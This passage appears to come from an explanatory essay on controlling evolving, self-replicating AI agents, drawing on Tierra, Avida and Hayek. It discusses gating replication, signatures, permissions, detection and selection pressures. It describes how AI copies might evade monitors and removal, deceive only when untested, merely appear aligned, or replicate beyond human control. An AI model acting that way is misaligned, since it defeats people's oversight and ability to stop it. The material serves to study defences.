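Selection can undo this control if a line produces a better copier before it dies out. With m = 0.8, each new arrival leads to four further copies on average. If one copy in 10,000 carries a change that raises m to 1.5, and there are five arrivals per generation, a lasting line would start about once every 860 generations. The interval would be about 180 generations with m = 0.95 and about 3,400 with m = 0.5, so defenders gain from pushing m well below 1.

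### Limiting variation

Too many copying errors can destroy a population. If copying alters each instruction with probability u, a genome of L instructions comes through unchanged with probability (1 − u)^L. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that a population can lose its best genome in this way, even if that genome copies itself faster than its mutants. Suppose it makes s times as many copies as they do, and that mutants almost never change back. It then persists only if

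s(1 − u)^L > 1.

The error rate at which this condition fails is the error threshold. Tierra's usual rate was one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which affects long genomes much more than short ones:

| Genome length | Exact copies, 1 error per 2,500 | Exact copies, 1 error per 1,000 | Advantage s needed, 1 error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 97% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 400 | 85% | 67% | 1.5 |
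| 700 | 76% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1,400 | 57% | 25% | 4.1 |

Ray saw two Tierran communities die out soon after their dominant genomes had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the mutation rate stayed the same. In one of them, the last few programs that could still copy themselves produced only sterile offspring. Ray suggested that the long genomes had "melted". A third community died abruptly when he raised the mutation rate to a high level.

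The third case is the clearest, because Ray changed the mutation rate directly. In the other two, small populations may also have contributed. A soup that holds 375 ancestors has room for only about 21 programs of 1,400 instructions, so the best programs could easily have died out by chance. A genome's total length can also be misleading, since errors in code that does nothing don't count towards the threshold. In another run, selection for large size produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. Even at one error per 2,500 instructions, only about one in 10,000 of these genomes would have copied exactly, so most of their code probably had little effect on copying.

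Raising the error rate would be a risky way to control a population. Selection could favour shorter genomes, more tolerant code or more accurate copying, as it did in Hintze's small language models. An increase that fell short of the threshold might only help the population adapt.

Preventing errors is more practical. Computers normally copy files exactly, and a program can detect almost any accidental change with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If programs discarded every copy with the wrong checksum, blind mutation during copying would nearly stop. Deliberate edits would still get through, because an agent that rewrites its prompt can also calculate a new checksum.

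A digital signature is harder to get around, because only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one. A machine that checks signatures would refuse to run an edited agent, but other machines would still run it. The signature also protects only the files it covers, so an agent with signed code and weights could still pass on different memories.

### Isolation and permissions

Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer partly because programs in real machine code might be too brittle to evolve. If they did evolve, they might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. They would also become obsolete along with the hardware they ran on. Tierra's programs are only data to the real computer, so Ray considered them no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

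That argument works because Tierra's instructions cannot run outside the simulator. Language-model agents write commands that ordinary computers can execute, so their sandboxes have to permit some real actions and block others. People also read what the agents write and may act on it. The NESS's blog commentary *Evolving AI* (2026) supports keeping evolving AI in complete isolation until people have tested and understood it, but asks whether a deceptive system might convince its users that it was safe to release.

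Permissions can also limit what programs do to each other inside a sandbox. If Tierra had stopped programs from executing each other's code, its parasites, social programs and cheaters could not have reproduced, while the ancestor still could have.

Blocking execution would not have stopped programs from exploiting the system itself. In one long run, a program doubled its share of processor time by requesting twice the memory it needed.

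Mutations in a program cannot change the operating system's rules, but selection can favour programs that get around them. Rules that rely on recognising trusted programs are especially vulnerable. In Stringmol, for example, parasites descended from mutated copiers could get past the copiers' checks. Hickinbotham and colleagues point to a similar result in RNA experiments, where short-lived parasites arose from mutated replicators while an older parasite lineage persisted and evolved.

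An agent descended from an approved one could inherit its passwords and access rights. To prevent this, permissions would have to apply to one exact version of an agent and lapse when the agent changes.

### Property and money

Permissions can prevent theft, but programs may still need services from each other. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler compared natural ecosystems with markets to find out which rules would lead evolving programs to cooperate. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no alternative can displace once they are common.

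Animals can take what they need by force, so predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armor. Plants compete wastefully too. Trees, for example, grow tall trunks to get above their neighbours. In an idealised market, nobody can take anything without its owner's consent. Miller and Drexler expected successful programs in such a market to be "productive and wary", offering useful services and checking what they buy. Human societies enforce property rights imperfectly, by catching and punishing thieves, but a computer system could make theft impossible.

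Miller and Drexler also proposed a remedy for the kind of parasite that had appeared in Eurisko, where a rule gained worth by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. They thought the underlying problem was that rules could create value from nothing. Banning self-reward would not solve it, because two rules could reward each other. They therefore suggested that programs pay for processor time and services with a currency they could transfer but not create. If two rules have 100 units between them and each spends one unit per round on processor time, they will run out of money after 50 rounds, however much they pay each other, unless someone else pays them.

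Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested these ideas in a system called Hayek. Its programs work on a problem by taking turns to own it:

- Each program estimates how valuable the problem would be after its own actions. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
- The highest bidder pays the previous owner, becomes the new owner and carries out its actions.
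- The new owner keeps any reward for solving the problem and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

A program that buys the problem for 5 units and sells it for 9 gains 4. These sales only move money between programs, so the programs can grow richer as a group only by earning rewards from outside. Rich programs create mutated offspring, give them starting money and take a share of their profits. Programs also pay a small tax on the instructions they execute, and the system removes any program whose money falls below the amount it started with.

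The Hayek program learned to rebuild stacks of up to 200 coloured blocks in the right order, although it got a reward only at the end. The other methods that Baum and Durdanovic considered handled stacks of at most eight blocks. In several runs on the sliding puzzle Rush Hour, Hayek solved 15 of the 40 puzzles.

Baum and Durdanovic then tried breaking the economy's rules. In one version, the highest bidder was only the most likely winner, so an owner could no longer refuse to sell by bidding high. This version never solved problems with more than six blocks. When new programs got money from outside, or a bug let programs create it, they evolved to exploit this money and stopped cooperating on the problems. The economy also collapsed if the tax on instructions was too high. The bidding experiment changed only one rule, so it is good evidence that property rights matter, at least in Hayek.

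The Hayek system did not have some of the difficulties that a population of agents would face, because only one program could act at a time and the software could easily check whether the blocks were in the right order. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that a market with secure property could still have fraud, monopolies and too few services that benefit everyone. The simulated arithmetic market, for example, had no wary customers to reject wrong answers.

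Charging for resources can limit a population's size. If each copy costs $10 a day to run and customers pay $1,000 a day in total, no more than 100 copies can keep running. But charging doesn't give people control over reproduction. In the market that Miller and Drexler wanted, successful programs could buy more processor time and make altered copies of themselves without anyone's approval. Programs that broke into other people's computers would avoid the charges.

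### Removing offenders

Removing harmful programs favours variants that are hard to remove, and The NESS argues that any control on evolving AI would have this effect.

Doctors combine drugs against some infections to slow the evolution of resistance, and combining detection methods could work against harmful programs too. Suppose there are 100 million copies of a harmful program, and for each of two detection methods, one copy in a million can evade it. If defenders use only the first method, about 100 copies survive. These may grow back to 100 million, almost all able to evade the first method and about 100 also able to evade the second. If the two kinds of evasion are independent, only one copy in a trillion of the original population can evade both methods. If defenders use both from the start, the chance that any copy survives is therefore about 1 in 10,000.

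That calculation is less reassuring if a language model designs the changes, because it could add both kinds of evasion in one edit. To do so deliberately, the model would need to know something about the detection methods, so keeping them secret could reduce the advantage of foresight. Even then, selection would still favour any copies that happened to evade those methods.

A detection method that searches for a known piece of code fails once that code changes, which is why Ray worried about evolving viruses. Monitoring for unusual use of memory and processor time is harder to evade, because a program can change its code more easily than it can do without these resources. A variant might still avoid notice by copying itself more slowly, but it would then leave fewer descendants in a given time.

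Farmers often delay pesticide resistance by leaving some fields untreated, so that susceptible insects survive and mate with resistant ones. This strategy would be less useful against programs that don't recombine. Susceptible copies could outcompete resistant ones only if evading the defenses slowed copying, and defenders would have to leave harmful programs running in the meantime.

### Diversity and uniformity

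How far a harmful program or text spreads also depends on how similar its potential hosts are. Suppose an infected agent meets 12 others and infects 20% of those that are susceptible. If all 12 are susceptible, it infects 2.4 on average and the outbreak can grow. If only a third are, it infects 0.8 on average and the outbreak dies out. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one harmful text spread among agents based on some models but not others, so mixing models might keep such outbreaks from growing.

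Uniformity also left Tierra's social programs open to cheaters. But parasites can affect diversity too, and they helped to preserve it in Avida and perhaps in Tierra.

Diversity doesn't guarantee protection. Avida's parasites evolved to perform several tasks, which let them infect several types of host. Varied agents also take more work to test and repair than identical ones, because a single update can fix a flaw in all the identical agents. And when unauthorised copies vary, each new variant is another chance for them to evade removal.

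### What Müller and colleagues propose

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose several of these controls. They want to "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures".

Gating replication means requiring human approval before an AI system deploys itself or runs itself on a server, according to The Brighter Side of News. Müller and colleagues also call for licensing, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system. If companies that rent out computers refused unapproved copies, fewer attempts at copying would succeed, which would lower m directly. But gating wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into computers, and it would be much weaker for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall every copy.

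Treating variants as genetic material means recording where adapters and merged models come from and reviewing them before use. If an adapter later proved harmful, a complete record would identify every model that had inherited it. Rana and Singh would extend these records to prompts, memories, tools and deployment settings, and would require developers to sign agent variants so that the variants could be revoked later. Records don't stop variation, though, and unreviewed variants could spread sooner than reviewed ones. The records would help most if computers also blocked unregistered variants from running.

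Rana and Singh object that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when such controls should apply. They suggest conditions for releasing powerful agents, including no independent purchases of cloud computing, separate logs of risky actions, and tests of whether an agent can be shut down in unfamiliar situations. Most of these are yes-or-no requirements, so they don't measure how close a population is to sustaining itself. Researchers could measure this by estimating m from how often agents succeed in copying themselves and how quickly defenders remove the copies. These estimates would quickly go out of date as models improved.

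Müller and colleagues would change what selection rewards by routinely testing for deception and penalising it. This is probably the easiest proposal for selection to undo, because selection can favour systems that deceive only when nobody is testing them, much as Avida's programs evolved to slow down when tested. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can also miss rare failures.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this kind of control as a penalty on the replication of AI systems people judge to be self-directed. A compliant system avoids the penalty, but compliance has its own disadvantage. An AI might also only appear aligned, or replicate through channels people don't control. The paper discusses whether alignment would last after "decoupling", the point at which replication no longer depends on human decisions.

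Suppose nothing rewards compliance except a penalty that people impose on self-directed systems, and that without this penalty compliant systems leave 10% fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones. While people control replication, a penalty of more than 10% is enough for compliant systems to gain share. If that control ends when only 1% of systems are self-directed, these make up half of the population after about 44 generations. Compliance could last longer if people still had something to offer in return, such as money or computing power that the systems could not get elsewhere.
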